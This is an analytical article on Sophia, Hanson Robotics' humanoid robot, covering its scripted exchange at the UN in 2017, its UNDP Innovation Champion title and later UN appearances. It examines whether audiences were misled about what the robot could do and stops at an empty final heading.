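# Sophia the robot at the United Nations and as UNDP Innovation Champion

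## Sophia's exchange with Amina Mohammed in October 2017

In October 2017, Sophia exchanged a few lines with Amina Mohammed, Deputy Secretary-General of the United Nations, at a meeting in New York. Sophia is a humanoid robot with an expressive face. Hanson Robotics, a company in Hong Kong, builds and exhibits it, and first switched it on in February 2016. In November 2017, the Asia-Pacific arm of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) named the robot an "Innovation Champion".

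Sophia was famous before either event. Hanson Robotics first showed the robot to the public in March 2016, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. In an early CNBC interview, Hanson asked it whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it said that it did. Thomas Riccio (2021), in *Sophia Robot*, an article in the performance journal *TDR*, credits such lines to Audrey Brown, the robot's main writer until early 2018, and notes that they drew media attention, as intended. Riccio himself wrote characters for Hanson's earlier robots and was the company's creative director from early 2018 to early 2019. Leskin's *Why in the World Was a Robot Named Sophia*, published on the day of the UN meeting, noted that the robot had also appeared on Jimmy Fallon's talk show and the cover of *Elle Brasil*. In June 2017 it was the main attraction at a UN-hosted conference on AI in Geneva, according to IndustryWeek's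 *AI 'Good for the World'... Says Robot* (2017). In an interview that the World Economic Forum (2017) carried in November 2017, the reporter first asked whether the robot still wanted to destroy humans.

### How the robot spoke

Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, described the robot's three ways of producing speech in a June 2018 note that Riccio quotes.

The simplest was a "timeline editor". Someone wrote the words beforehand, staff loaded them, and the robot spoke them on cue. The company used this for speeches and occasionally for press interviews when it had the questions in advance. The scripts Riccio prints include stage directions such as "smiles broadly" and "looks sad". A script could also cover a conversation. For a 2018 graduation at the Rhode Island School of Design, Riccio wrote both sides of a dialogue and rehearsed it with the school's president.

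For freer conversation, the robot used a chatbot, a program that matches what it hears to a reply. As Brown described it to Riccio, the robot sent a recording of the speaker's voice over the internet to Google's servers, which returned lower-case text without punctuation. A dialogue program searched that text for keywords and picked the best match from a large stock of prepared replies. Goertzel added that it sometimes took a reply from a website or generated one partly at random. During the search, the robot made pre-set head and face movements so that it appeared to be thinking. Brown said it could not handle a long sentence with three or four clauses and some backtracking.

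The third mode was OpenCog, experimental software that Goertzel and others designed as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. In mid-2018 Goertzel still described it as mostly at the research stage.

Riccio, citing Jeanne Lim, the company's marketing chief and later its chief executive, reports that 90 per cent of Sophia's early events were scripted. Better software later let the robot switch between script and chatbot during a single appearance.

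Goertzel had given a shorter account in January 2018, after Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, attacked the robot on Twitter. Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* paraphrased him as saying that Sophia ran "sophisticated chatbot" software when talking to a journalist, a pre-programmed script when giving a speech at the United Nations, and sometimes OpenCog. This is the nearest thing to a statement from the company about Sophia's UN appearances, but it is a reporter's paraphrase, and it describes a general practice for speeches, while the exchange with Mohammed was a dialogue.

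### The meeting of 11 October

The exchange took place at a joint meeting of the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) and the Second Committee, the General Assembly's economic and financial committee. The meeting was about the effects of rapid technological change on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals on poverty, health, the environment and other issues that UN members have set for 2030. The United Nations' concept note for *The future of Everything* (2017), dated 19 September, provides for three hours of presentations and discussion with experts from government, universities, business and civil society, and does not mention a robot. The United Nations' advance notice of *The Future of Everything* (2017), which the press office sent out later, devotes a paragraph to the "life-like robot 'Sophia'" and lists "Sophia, Humanoid Robot" last among the participants.

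In the United Nations' programme for *The future of everything* (2017), Marie Chatardová of the Czech Republic, President of ECOSOC, was scheduled to speak at 10:00, followed by Sven Jürgenson of Estonia, who chaired the Second Committee. Mohammed's opening remarks were scheduled for 10:10, and a "brief dialogue" between her and Sophia for 10:15. The moderator was due to take over at 10:25, so the exchange had ten minutes at most. Another version of the programme has no entry for the dialogue but leaves the same time free.

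The robot then stayed on for the panel. "Sophia and Dr. David Hanson" presented first, followed by Stephen Ibaraki, an investor; Rita Kimani, co-founder of the Kenyan company FarmDrive; Jeffrey Schnapp, who directs Harvard's metaLAB; and Dickson Despommier, a Columbia professor known for his work on growing food in tall buildings. The robot has its own entry, just before Hanson's, in the United Nations' speaker biographies for *The future of everything* (2017). The entry reads like publicity copy, describing Sophia as a "media darling" that has met "key decision makers" in banking, insurance, car manufacturing and other industries.

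Chatardová and Jürgenson afterwards issued the United Nations' informal summary of *The Future of Everything* (2017). They called Sophia the first humanoid robot to take part in an official UN meeting and wrote that the conversation with Mohammed had given participants a glimpse of the future. They did not record the robot's answers. The UN's news and press services, the newspapers and a video transcript together preserve most of the wording, with small differences between them.

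### Two questions and two answers

In a transcript made for an online course, Coventry University's *Sophia the Robot by Hanson Robotics*, the robot begins by thanking its hosts, calls the UN one of humanity's greatest accomplishments and ends its greeting with "I am here to help humanity create the future."

Mohammed asked Sophia what it could do better than a human. According to Africanews' *Nigerian Amina Mohammed interacts with Sophia the robot at the UN* (2017), Sophia replied that it was a social robot, a year and a half old, that could see her, hold full conversations, make thousands of facial expressions and "understand speech and meaning behind words". It flexed the fingers of its new hands. In IBTimes UK's *Watch social robot Sophia talk about artificial intelligence at the UN*, Sophia ended by saying that people learn social and emotional intelligence by instinct, whereas it was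 "just starting to grasp the simplest elements of this", and then smiled at the audience.

Sophia's reply listed abilities but did not make the comparison Mohammed had asked for. The claim about facial expressions was fair, as they were the robot's real strength. The claims that it could hold "full conversations" and understand the meaning behind words are harder to justify, because it looked for keywords and, according to its own writer, got lost in long sentences.

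Mohammed's second question was the serious one. She asked what the UN could do to help people in many parts of the world who have no internet or electricity. UN News' *At UN, robot Sophia joins meeting on artificial intelligence and sustainable development* reports that Sophia began by quoting the science fiction writer William Gibson: "the future is already here. It's just not very evenly distributed". It said the good news was that AI and automation produce more with fewer resources. If "we are smarter" and look for results in which everybody wins, it said, AI could help distribute the food and energy that the world already has. According to IBTimes UK, Sophia ended by saying that as humans harness more advanced AI, everything, including technology, may become more evenly distributed. The exchange drew "big applause", according to UN News.

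The moderator, Jennifer Strong of the *Wall Street Journal*, later asked a third question, about what the UN could do to support innovation for the goals. The UN's meetings coverage, *Entrepreneur Urges Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Benefit of All in Second Committee*, paraphrases the reply in one sentence: leaders must work together to build an equitable, standard infrastructure.

### Who wrote the answers

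No source states outright that the exchange with Mohammed was scripted, but Riccio's article comes close. It quotes the Gibson line and credits it to the Hanson Robotics Writing Team, the label Riccio uses for scripts that several people worked on. In the article's reference list, the source of the line is titled after this meeting, the joint session of the Second Committee and ECOSOC in New York.

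The entry is dated 13 October, two days after the event, which could be a filing date, a mistake, or a sign that somebody wrote the text up afterwards. Riccio gives the quotation while describing the robot's later visits to Cambodia and Armenia, and includes a sentence about environmentally responsible technology that is not in the press reports of the exchange. That sentence also appears, almost word for word, in a 2018 text for the robot's chatbot. The writers regularly reused their material, so the repetition is not surprising, but it makes it harder to tell which words were said on which day.

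A script is by far the most likely explanation for the answer about electricity. A company text named after the meeting contains the quotation that Mohammed heard. Goertzel described UN speeches as scripted, and Riccio writes that the robot's conference appearances in general were "precisely scripted and rehearsed". If the answer was scripted, someone at Hanson Robotics must have known the question, or at least its subject, beforehand. The greeting and the list of abilities were probably scripted too. The answer to Strong is general enough to have come from either a script or the chatbot.

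Brown was the main writer at the time. But according to Riccio, who was not on the staff in October 2017, Hanson wrote the scripts for important presentations, such as a prominent AI event, either alone or with one writer and Lim. One or more of these people very probably wrote the words that the UN audience applauded.

### What the answer left out

Mohammed had asked what the UN could do, but the reply included no action the UN could take. It contained no programme, no source of money and no way to bring electricity or an internet connection to a village that has neither. The Gibson line neatly restates the problem without answering it. The rest of the reply was about sharing existing things efficiently, not about people who lack access.

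The claim about food and energy has some merit. Software can plan deliveries and balance a power grid, and reducing waste leaves more to distribute. But a household with no connection to the grid gains nothing from better balancing, and people often go hungry because they have no money or live in a war zone. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a fair share and get the owners of the food and fuel to agree. Sophia's answer addressed none of this. It was also so full of conditions ("if", "could", "it is possible") that hardly anything in it could turn out to be false.

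Three weeks earlier, the organisers had been more careful about technological change, warning in the United Nations concept note: "Its impact on poverty, hunger, and inequality have yet to be proven."

Some of the human panellists did little better than the lines written for Sophia. When the delegate of Mauritius asked how poor countries would get access to the technology, Ibaraki replied, according to the United Nations coverage, that the challenge would eventually solve itself because AI would probably appear in all devices. When the delegate of the International Telecommunication Union asked about affordable internet access, Schnapp at least proposed that governments treat broadband as a civil right. Sophia's later remark about infrastructure was thin, but it came closer to addressing Mohammed's question than the reply Mohammed got.

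### The rest of the morning

In a speech minutes before the dialogue, Mohammed said that technology could raise food security and cut waste, and she mentioned a virtual farmers' market in Zambia and drones that plant seeds. But she said it was no "silver bullet" and would make existing inequalities worse without good management. UN News quotes her as saying that technology's influence should depend on "the actions of us, humans, not by machines". Her speech made a more even distribution depend on work by governments and others, whereas the robot's answer presented it as something that would come as AI advances.

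Hanson told the delegates that machines were coming to life and that nobody knew when they would be alive as complete organisms, so people had to make sure the machines would care about humanity. According to the chairs' United Nations summary, Hanson called for a "super-benevolent" superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and also kinder. To get there, Hanson recommended SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services. Hanson had an interest in promoting it, and three months later Business Insider identified Hanson as its chairman and Goertzel as its chief executive. When the delegate of Sierra Leone asked how makers would keep robots from picking up the worst human values, Hanson said "It comes down to love" after talking about abstract reasoning and machines that understand the consequences of their actions.

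Hanson had already expected at the Geneva conference in June that fully sentient machines could emerge within a few years, according to the AFP report *AI 'good for the world'... says ultra-lifelike robot* (2017). The robot spoke similarly after the New York panel. In UN News' *A robot's 'father' discusses progress in artificial intelligence and reveals a future* (2017), it looks forward to predicting possible futures "to choose the best path for humanity", which is close to what Mohammed had said that morning machines should not do.

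Kimani, whose company FarmDrive helps small farmers in Kenya get credit, gave the most direct reply to the optimism about AI, asking whether robots would make any difference to those farmers. According to the United Nations summary of the talk, for many farmers in rural Africa robots and AI "are not the answer to ...", and access to finance is one of the biggest of those challenges. The farmers had no smartphones, so FarmDrive had them send messages from the basic mobile phones they already owned. It used their revenue figures to estimate the risk of a loan, which helped banks assess them as borrowers.

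Kimani objected to putting technology before people's needs. IISD (2017), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, recorded the objection as "we need to drive technology not technology to drive us". Kimani had started with farmers who could not borrow and looked for a tool that would reach them, whereas Sophia's answer started with AI and never addressed the people without electricity. Kimani was not against the technology itself, and the United Nations biography mentions machine learning among FarmDrive's methods.

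## The UNDP title and Sophia's later appearances for UN bodies

UNDP in Asia and the Pacific named Sophia its Innovation Champion on 22 November 2017, six weeks after the meeting in New York. It did so at the Responsible Business Forum in Singapore, a three-day conference on what companies can do for the Sustainable Development Goals, which UNDP hosted with the organiser Global Initiatives. UNDP's press release bears that date, and Eco-Business' *What does a lipstick-wearing robot mean for the SDGs?* (2017) puts the unveiling on Wednesday morning, which was the 22nd. Zhang (2017), in *Sophia the AI Robot Is First Non-Human Recipient of UN Technology Innovation*, wrote on 23 November that UNDP had announced the title the day before. Some reference works give the date as 21 November, probably because the forum opened that day.

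### The forum in Singapore

The robot, which had a torso, two arms and a hairless head, sat on a table on the stage, wearing lipstick and a UNDP T-shirt. According to The New Paper's *This Saudi 'citizen' is a robot working for the UN*, around 900 people saw the introduction. Eco-Business reports an audience of 200 at a session where selected journalists and development experts asked questions, so there may have been two appearances. The New Paper noted that the answers were scripted.

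Reporters asked whether robots would take people's jobs. Sophia said robots would do "the boring work so you can get on with the creative work". It added that people had adapted to earlier industrial revolutions and that new jobs would appear this time too. That may be right in the long run, but it leaves out the people who lose their jobs in the meantime. In many of the countries where UNDP works, poor people live on dull, repetitive jobs, and a garment worker who loses one does not automatically find creative work.

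The robot also said it would draw up a charter of robot rights. It said UNDP championed women's rights and human rights, but asked, "will they protect and champion robot rights?" It added, "I'll get right to it, you know I don't need to sleep". Jaco Cilliers, UNDP's chief of policy and programme for the region, gave Sophia its first task on stage. The charter may have been that task, since the remark about sleep sounds like a reply to someone assigning work, but neither The New Paper nor Eco-Business mentions Cilliers. There is no sign that anyone ever wrote such a charter.

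The line about women's rights was awkward because four weeks earlier, on 25 October, Saudi Arabia had announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it was granting Sophia citizenship. Hanson later said the decision came as a surprise. Critics on social media, many of them writing in Arabic, objected that a robot with no headscarf and no male guardian now had more rights than Saudi women, who at the time needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. In December Hanson said that Sophia would use its citizenship to speak up for women's rights. By then UNDP, which counts gender equality among its goals, had already made Sophia its Innovation Champion and become associated with the controversy. The agency's Zimbabwe office later listed the citizenship ahead of the UN title among Sophia's distinctions in *AI and Innovation Week* (2024).

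UNDP also made a more substantial promise in Singapore. Haoliang Xu, the UN assistant secretary-general who directed UNDP's work in the region, said the agency would spend six months studying how AI, robots and other technologies affect development. He mentioned farming and city traffic as areas where these technologies might offer new solutions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UNDP to study impact of robotics & AI on sustainable development* (2017) focused on this promise rather than on the robot. The six months would have ended in May 2018, but no report or findings from the study are known.

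### What the title involved

UNDP described the role in a single sentence of its *Conference on Technology for Public Services and Development* (2018), a notice for an event in Nepal, writing that Sophia was championing the Sustainable Development Goals in Asia and the Pacific "with a focus on innovation". No written terms, list of duties, fee or end date have surfaced, so it is unclear whether either side paid the other. In practice, the role involved giving speeches and answering questions at events.

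Even a friendly interviewer from another UN body learned no more about the role. Mmantsetsa Marope was director of the International Bureau of Education, which works on school curricula and is part of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. In *Sophia the robot*, Marope (2021) asked whether education was part of the new role. The robot replied, without mentioning the title, that learning was an extremely important part of its life and that every child should have as many chances to learn as possible.

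The interview is dated February 2021 but is probably older. Marope calls the UNDP title recent, and the robot says that Hanson Robotics "is planning" a family of small educational robots, although the company released one of them, Little Sophia, in 2019 and 2020. The occasion for the interview was a partnership between the bureau, Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET, the AI marketplace that Hanson had recommended to delegates in New York, so the bureau was interviewing its partner's product. Asked about its part in the partnership, the robot said it hoped to serve "as a symbol and example of the future of compassionate, loving robots".

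The title was vague enough to be read in other ways. Zhang, citing UNDP's account on the Chinese social network Weibo, reported that Sophia had won the agency's second Technology Innovation Competition. The previous winner, Danielle Tait, had received 5,000 US dollars for a job-preparation app, and Zhang wondered what the robot would do with the same sum. This is almost certainly a misunderstanding. Somebody between UNDP's announcement and the article seems to have taken "champion" to mean the winner of a contest rather than an advocate. UNDP's own description mentions no contest or prize, and Zhang also wrote that Sophia would advocate the goals in the region, which would be unusual for a prizewinner.

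Hanson Robotics lists the UNDP title among its awards as "Innovation Champion 2017", alongside a gold medal from the Edison Awards and a place in Disney's programme for start-ups.

By 2023 the title had changed. UN News' *Meet the robots who are making the world a better place* calls Sophia UNDP's "first robot Innovation Ambassador". UNDP does not seem to have announced a new appointment or explained the new word, and its Zimbabwe office used both titles on the same page in 2024. The change may have come from Hanson Robotics. UN News attributes its description of the robot, as a "human-crafted science fiction character" that is also a research platform, to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications. But the description matches the company's page *Sophia* almost word for word and was almost certainly borrowed from it. That page also uses "Innovation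 Ambassador", but it is undated, so it is a guess that the title was borrowed from there too.

Calling Sophia an "Ambassador" made the role sound grander and closer to that of the actors and athletes whom UN agencies appoint as Goodwill Ambassadors. Descriptions of the role also tended to leave out its original limit to Asia and the Pacific.

### The claim to be the first non-human

In a November 2017 release, UNDP called Sophia the world's first non-human Innovation Champion. The claim is true but means little, because UNDP also called the robot its "first-ever Innovation Champion", so no human had held the title before it either.

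Others made a broader claim. Speakout's *SuperIntelligent Female Social Humanoid Robot*, a speakers' bureau's advertisement, bills Sophia as the "First Non-Human to be given a UN title". That is wrong, because Winnie the Pooh was the UN's Honorary Ambassador of Friendship in 1999, about 18 years earlier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN drops Wonder Woman* (2016). Tinker Bell, the fairy from *Peter Pan*, became an honorary ambassador for the environment in 2009, and Red, from the video game Angry Birds, held a similar title in 2016.

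If "non-human" is meant to include a machine standing in the room but not a cartoon bear, the accurate phrase is "first robot", which nobody disputes. The company also describes Sophia as partly a science fiction character, which weakens the distinction between Sophia and fictional characters such as Tinker Bell.

On 21 October 2016, the year before Sophia's appointment, the UN made the comic-book heroine Wonder Woman its Honorary Ambassador for the Empowerment of Women and Girls. Some UN staff stood and turned their backs during the ceremony, and around 45,000 people signed a petition from "concerned UN staffers" against the choice. The role ended on 16 December, according to The Express Tribune's *Wonder Woman dethroned from being UN ambassador after outcry* (2016).

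Jeffrey Brez, a UN spokesman, said that campaigns with fictional characters often last no more than a few months and that the Angry Birds had served for one day. Dawn (2016), citing CNN, reported that Brez also denied that the petition had anything to do with the end of the appointment. His account is hard to reconcile with a promise made in October by the president of the publisher, DC Entertainment, of initiatives "over the course of the next year". The protests probably cut the appointment short, though the UN never said so.

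One of the protesters had told the *Guardian* that the job needed somebody who could speak, travel, give interviews and have an opinion. Sophia could do the first three, but the opinions it expressed in Singapore were those of the people who wrote its lines.

### Kathmandu and the events that borrowed the title

UNDP's office in Nepal had the new Innovation Champion give the keynote speech at a one-day conference in Kathmandu on 21 March 2018. The conference was about technology for public services. Nepal was setting up local governments under a new federal system, and UNDP wanted to show their leaders, including mayors from remote municipalities, what technology could do for them. A photograph in Gulf Times shows Renaud Meyer, UNDP's country director, introducing the robot.

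Sophia told an audience that Gulf Times put at "dozens of people" that Nepal was "a growing technology hub". Business Standard's *Humanoid Robo Sofiya calls to save the planet* (2018) reports that Sophia said technology and AI could help to end poverty and hunger, fight corruption and ensure gender equality, and that "with the help of the internet we can connect remote parts of the country". Sophia was repeating its New York answer, and again did not tell the mayors of poorly connected places how to get a connection or pay for it.

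The human speakers said more on this point. Mahabir Pun of Nepal's National Innovation Centre presented a project to fly medicines to remote areas by drone and bring laboratory samples back. Lal Bahadur Khatri of the Inland Revenue Office talked about almost ten years of running an online tax system. Sophia was also scheduled to visit the stalls of an innovation fair and meet the inventors, a role that suits a machine built for short encounters better than giving a policy speech.

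UNDP put little effort into its description of the robot. Its March 2018 notice places the New York meeting in "October this year", so UNDP evidently reused text from 2017. The notice repeats a sentence that Zhang had also published in November, about unnamed experts who believe that AI such as Sophia marks the coming of a fourth industrial revolution.

The title became part of Sophia's publicity, and other organisers used it at their own events. In April 2019 Sophia had fifteen minutes to sum up the conclusions of the Western Balkans Digital Summit, a conference for the region's governments and companies. Gavrilović (2019), in *Summary of conclusions*, identified the robot by its UNDP title and recorded it saying that AI was changing farming, healthcare and finance, that governments were pursuing digital transformation, and that many of the companies present were developing AI. Almost all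 of this could have been said without listening to the summit. MBRF, a foundation in Dubai, also put the title in its speaker biography for a conference on knowledge. Its wording, that Sophia "has served as" Innovation Ambassador, does not make clear whether the role continues. Neither event shows that UNDP sent Sophia to speak.

### The press conference in Geneva

Sophia's involvement with ITU began before its involvement with UNDP. The robot attended ITU's first AI for Good summit, held in Geneva in June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American organiser of technology prizes. Cheney (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence for Good sees development applications*, wrote that Sophia was perhaps the most photographed individual there.

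Sophia returned to the summit in July 2023 as UNDP's ambassador. On 7 July, ITU presented nine humanoid robots to reporters, alongside some of their makers, at what it called the world's first press conference of its kind. One of the others, a healthcare robot named Grace, came out of a partnership between Sophia's maker, Hanson Robotics, and SingularityNET. According to the United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), the moderator, Chris Cartwright, said the point was to show "the capabilities, and perhaps the limitations of state-of-the-art robotics".

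In an answer that made headlines, Sophia said humanoid robots could lead with "a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness than human leaders" because they did not have the same biases or emotions and could process large amounts of data quickly. Sophia was more modest when discussing work with people. Salon's *Humanoid robots address concerns at AI summit in Geneva* (2023) reports it saying that AI can supply "unbiased data" while humans supply emotional intelligence and creativity.

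Both answers rest on a mistake, because AI systems learn from material that people have produced and selected, and they pick up people's biases from it. A robot that speaks some scripted lines also has its writers' biases. The United Nations distributed the claim about leadership to broadcasters in a three-minute video package without correcting it, and the video's transcript has "done by A that" instead of "unbiased data".

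Hanson was on the panel, according to DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023). His reported remarks from the summit are gentler than Sophia's. He called for AI that can "speak to the human heart" and "align with human values", according to DailyAI's *Cutting-edge android robots offer their opinions at UN AI summit*.

Newsday's *Humanoid robots say they could be better leaders* (2023) reports that the organisers did not specify how much of what the robots said was scripted, so it is impossible to say how far anyone had prepared the leadership answer. The organisers asked reporters to speak slowly and clearly, and blamed delays on the internet connection. There were still awkward pauses, sound problems and inconsistent replies. Desdemona, a robot with a rock star persona, said that it did not believe in limitations, but reporters probably learned more about the technology's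 limits from these problems than from the robots' answers.

After Sophia received the title, UN bodies ran only a few known events with it, years apart, and these look more like separate invitations than a campaign. Devex's *Can the UN tame artificial intelligence?* therefore overstates the robot's part when it calls Sophia the UN's "spirit animal" for AI and puts it at the forefront of a public relations campaign to win the UN a role in managing the technology.

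### Harare, December 2024

The longest of those events took place outside Asia and the Pacific. UNDP's Zimbabwe office brought Sophia to Harare as the special guest of an AI and Innovation Week, which it held with the government and the University of Zimbabwe from 9 to 13 December 2024. UNDP introduced the robot as a "global icon" that had appeared at the UN General Assembly, though it had strictly appeared before one of the Assembly's committees.

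The Star's *Sophia, a famous robot and global icon of AI, wins hearts* (2024) describes the robot's lively visit to Harare. Cabinet ministers, academics and students asked it about climate change, drug abuse and the law, and children asked about its birth and its links to God. When the talk became personal, the robot said it had no romantic feelings towards humans. It apologised to a man who complained that it was avoiding looking at him. On the last day it wore Zimbabwe's national dress. The robot seems to have coped with whatever the crowd asked, whereas the organisers in Singapore had needed prepared questions. The Star does not explain how the robot produced its answers.

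Some people misunderstood whose robot Sophia was. News Central's *Zimbabwe Prepares to Unveil First Humanoid Robot* said the country was about to reveal "its first humanoid robot", as if Zimbabwe had built or bought Sophia.

During the visit, UNDP said it hoped the robot would inspire young Zimbabweans to go into AI, science and engineering. On its page about the week, UNDP said Sophia's engagement had "inspired Zimbabwe's youth to explore careers in AI and STEM fields". The office later listed the visit under the heading "Our Impact", next to 572 hectares of newly irrigated land and 8,600 survivors of gender-based violence who had received services, and credited it with "inspiring a national leap towards embracing AI". It supported this with a figure of 800 people, which is the number who attended. UNDP cites no survey or follow-up showing whether any of them chose a different course or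 career.

Sophia's latest recorded appearance for a UN body was in Harare, with none found from 2025 or 2026. In May 2025, UNDP in Asia and the Pacific gave a champion's title to Una, an AI character (UNDP, 2025), but it does not seem to have withdrawn Sophia's. In June 2026, Ho (2026) presented Sophia as a singer in *Meet Sophia the singing robot, as Hong Kong leads the way*.

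## Were audiences told what the robot could do?

When UNDP gave Sophia its title, technologists and journalists were already accusing Hanson Robotics of misleading the public about the robot. They objected less to the machine than to what people came to believe after watching it. The dispute is about the 2017 robot, which spoke from scripts and a keyword-matching chatbot. It is unclear whether later versions use large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

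### The critics' case

Hanson gave critics their best evidence when he said on an American talk show in 2017 that the robot was "basically alive". The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) called this "grossly misleading". The article names the host as Jimmy Kimmel, but this may be an error for Jimmy Fallon, who had Sophia on his show that April. Hanson often spoke this way. After the New York meeting, he told UN News that the aim was to keep developing such "life forms", with simulated hormones, breathing and other body cycles, until they explored their place in the world on their own.

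Hanson Robotics' website added to the impression by republishing Yakowicz's *Meet Sophia*, an article from *Inc.*, a business magazine. The headline it displayed, which the company did not write, called Sophia "The Robot that Looks, Thinks, and Talks Like a Human".

Sixteen days after the New York meeting, *Fortune* published a broader objection, *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*. Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) argued that giving AI "a human platform" creates more problems than it solves, because it gives the world a "false sense" of what AI is and can do. The article is written in the voice of Kriti Sharma, then vice president of AI at the accounting software company Sage. Sharma pointed out that a lot of AI has nothing to do with robots and never will, and wanted attention to go to uses in health care and transport. This objection would hold even if Sophia had spoken without a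 script, because a delegate who pictures AI as a talking robot would still misunderstand most of the field.

The best-known attack came from Yann LeCun at Facebook. On 4 January 2018 he shared a Business Insider interview with Sophia and wrote that the robot was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic". He suggested calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI", all names for an impressive front with nothing real behind it, and accused Business Insider of being "complicit in this scam".

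Whoever ran the robot's Twitter account answered that Sophia was "a bit hurt" and added, "I do not pretend to be who I am not." The Verge's *Facebook's head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* pointed out that the writer was a human pretending to be a robot. LeCun replied on Facebook on 17 January, in a post that The Daily Dot reprinted. He called Sophia a mechanically sophisticated puppet with "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says", and said that people's comments showed that many of them were being deceived.

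LeCun was right that the robot does not understand what it says. A program that searches a sentence for keywords does not know what electricity is, and when the robot recites a script, it does not search at all. He had less evidence that many people were deceived. The Verge found one Twitter user who asked whether Sophia or somebody at the company wrote the tweets and, when another user asked if the question was serious, said they had no idea. The question was reasonable, because the account was written in the first person.

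### The company's defence

In November 2017, Goertzel told The Verge that "None of this is what I would call AGI", a quotation National Geographic later repeated. He later told Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He also explained the robot's workings in interviews and in a note of June 2018. The Verge published its interview a month after the New York meeting of 11 October and 12 days before the Singapore ceremony, and the other explanations came later, so none of them could have helped the delegates in New York.

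Goertzel also spoke only for himself. When The Verge asked how he reconciled his position with Hanson's remarks, he said that Hanson "always speaks from his heart" and was a sculptor who felt he was making his sculptures come alive. That may well be true, but it does not help a listener who takes "alive" literally.

His second argument was that Sophia's AI was as real as Facebook's. Both were narrow AI, meaning software that does particular tasks, and he called it "outrageous" to treat one as real and the other as fake. He has a point. The robot tracked faces, recognised emotions and used neural networks to produce some of its movements, and Goertzel thought the way it combined perception, action and dialogue was cutting-edge. The Verge agreed that it was "not a toy", though it thought the work less groundbreaking than that of university labs or DeepMind, Google's AI company. But LeCun was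 complaining that people took the robot's words as a sign of intelligence, and the words of the answer about electricity that the UN audience applauded almost certainly came from a person.

Goertzel's third argument was that most people do not care. Even when someone tells them that Sophia does not understand, he said, they "want to relate to her as a character anyway". Giulio Di Sturco, who photographed the robot, told National Geographic that he felt "kind of a connection" with it while knowing it was not human. Goertzel himself later had a stronger experience. While playing music with Desdemona, another robot he had built, he briefly believed that it was sentient, and then realised that this was nonsense, according to Metz (2022), in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?*

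If Goertzel is right, though, the company would have lost very little by being honest about what the robot could do, because people who enjoy the character after learning how it works would have enjoyed it just as much at the United Nations.

He was less careful when he described what the robot was for. He told The Verge that audiences did not follow him when he talked about probabilistic logic, but that when he showed them "a beautiful smiling robot face", they got the feeling that AGI might be near. He said it was "not ideal" that some people thought Sophia already had AGI. But since he expected AGI within five to ten years, he thought believing it had already arrived was a smaller error than believing it never would. He also called the benefit of worldwide publicity to a start-up "obvious".

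Critics can fairly cite this as a limited admission. Goertzel said he was content for Sophia's face to persuade people that AGI was close. He did not say he wanted them to think Sophia was an AGI. What he did say is bad enough, because a rubber face is not evidence about AGI, and people convinced by it had no good reason to believe his forecast, even if the forecast was right.

Riccio, the company's former creative director, defends Sophia as art and says that judging it against the most advanced AI misses the point. Hanson told him in 2018 that "through fiction comes greater truth", so a character limited to what robots could do at the time would not be "able to deliver the truth".

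This defence works well for a play, where the audience knows that somebody wrote the lines, but less well for a UN meeting that listed the robot as a participant alongside an investor and two professors. Riccio says openly that the writers presented Sophia as young and "still learning" so that a malfunction looked like a child's stumble and won sympathy. He asks in the article whether Sophia is "an elaborate deception" and whether he was complicit, and answers that it is "a matter of perception". He also warns that people can be "lulled into thinking robots think and feel on their own".

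In June 2018 Riccio wrote the robot a speech for CogX, a conference in London, which his reference list titles "Sophia responds to Yann LeCun". In it, Sophia calls itself a prototype and says its social presence belongs to "the humans who control the physical space". This was more candid than anything Sophia is known to have said at the United Nations, but the company was still answering the charge that the robot was a puppet with a speech someone had written for it.

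### What the UN events disclosed

None of the UN's written accounts of the New York meeting mentions a script. The programme announced a "brief dialogue", the chairs' summary called it a conversation, and UN News described a "brief interaction" and captioned its video as Mohammed interviewing Sophia. Journalists used similar language, and Leskin wrote that the robot "held a conversation" with Mohammed. Someone may have told the delegates aloud that the exchange was prepared, but none of the published accounts records this.

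The UN's interview with Hanson was no more informative. After describing his plans for simulated hormones, UN News said in its own words that "Sophia's AI is continuing to evolve". It then reported that the robot, when asked where it saw itself in five years, said it hoped to have legs and perhaps be a famous stage entertainer. Readers could not tell whether the robot or a writer had produced this answer.

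The lack of an explanation matters more because the robot's speech included false claims that it could converse fully and understand meaning, and the speech itself seemed to demonstrate those abilities. Some UN staff probably knew the claims were false, since the company seems to have had the questions in advance.

Six weeks later in Singapore, The New Paper reported that the robot's responses were scripted and that the questions had been prepared to suit it. This newspaper report is the clearest disclosure about any of Sophia's UN appearances. The reporters at the media conference evidently knew, but it is not clear whether the 900 people at the introduction did. The article also softened the point by describing scripting as a stage that Sophia was "currently" at, reporting "high hopes" that it would soon be conversational, and saying people hoped it would find solutions to development problems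 itself as it learned more. A reader could easily have concluded that the robot was learning slowly, when it was reciting sentences other people had written.

The later events were not much clearer, and even the organisers of the 2023 press conference in Geneva left the amount of scripting open.

UN audiences did not see the kind of mistakes that Sophia made in an unscripted interview at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2017. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, Edwards got answers that ranged "from impressive to nonsensical". The robot replied sensibly when asked whether it was male or female. But when Edwards asked how it learned things, it said, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?" Goertzel, who was looking after the robot that day, agreed that it did not know how it learned. Edwards was still impressed, but anyone who read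 the interview could see roughly where the robot's abilities ended. A script prevents such mistakes, which are the easiest way for an audience to notice that it is listening to a chatbot or a recitation.

### Deception without intent

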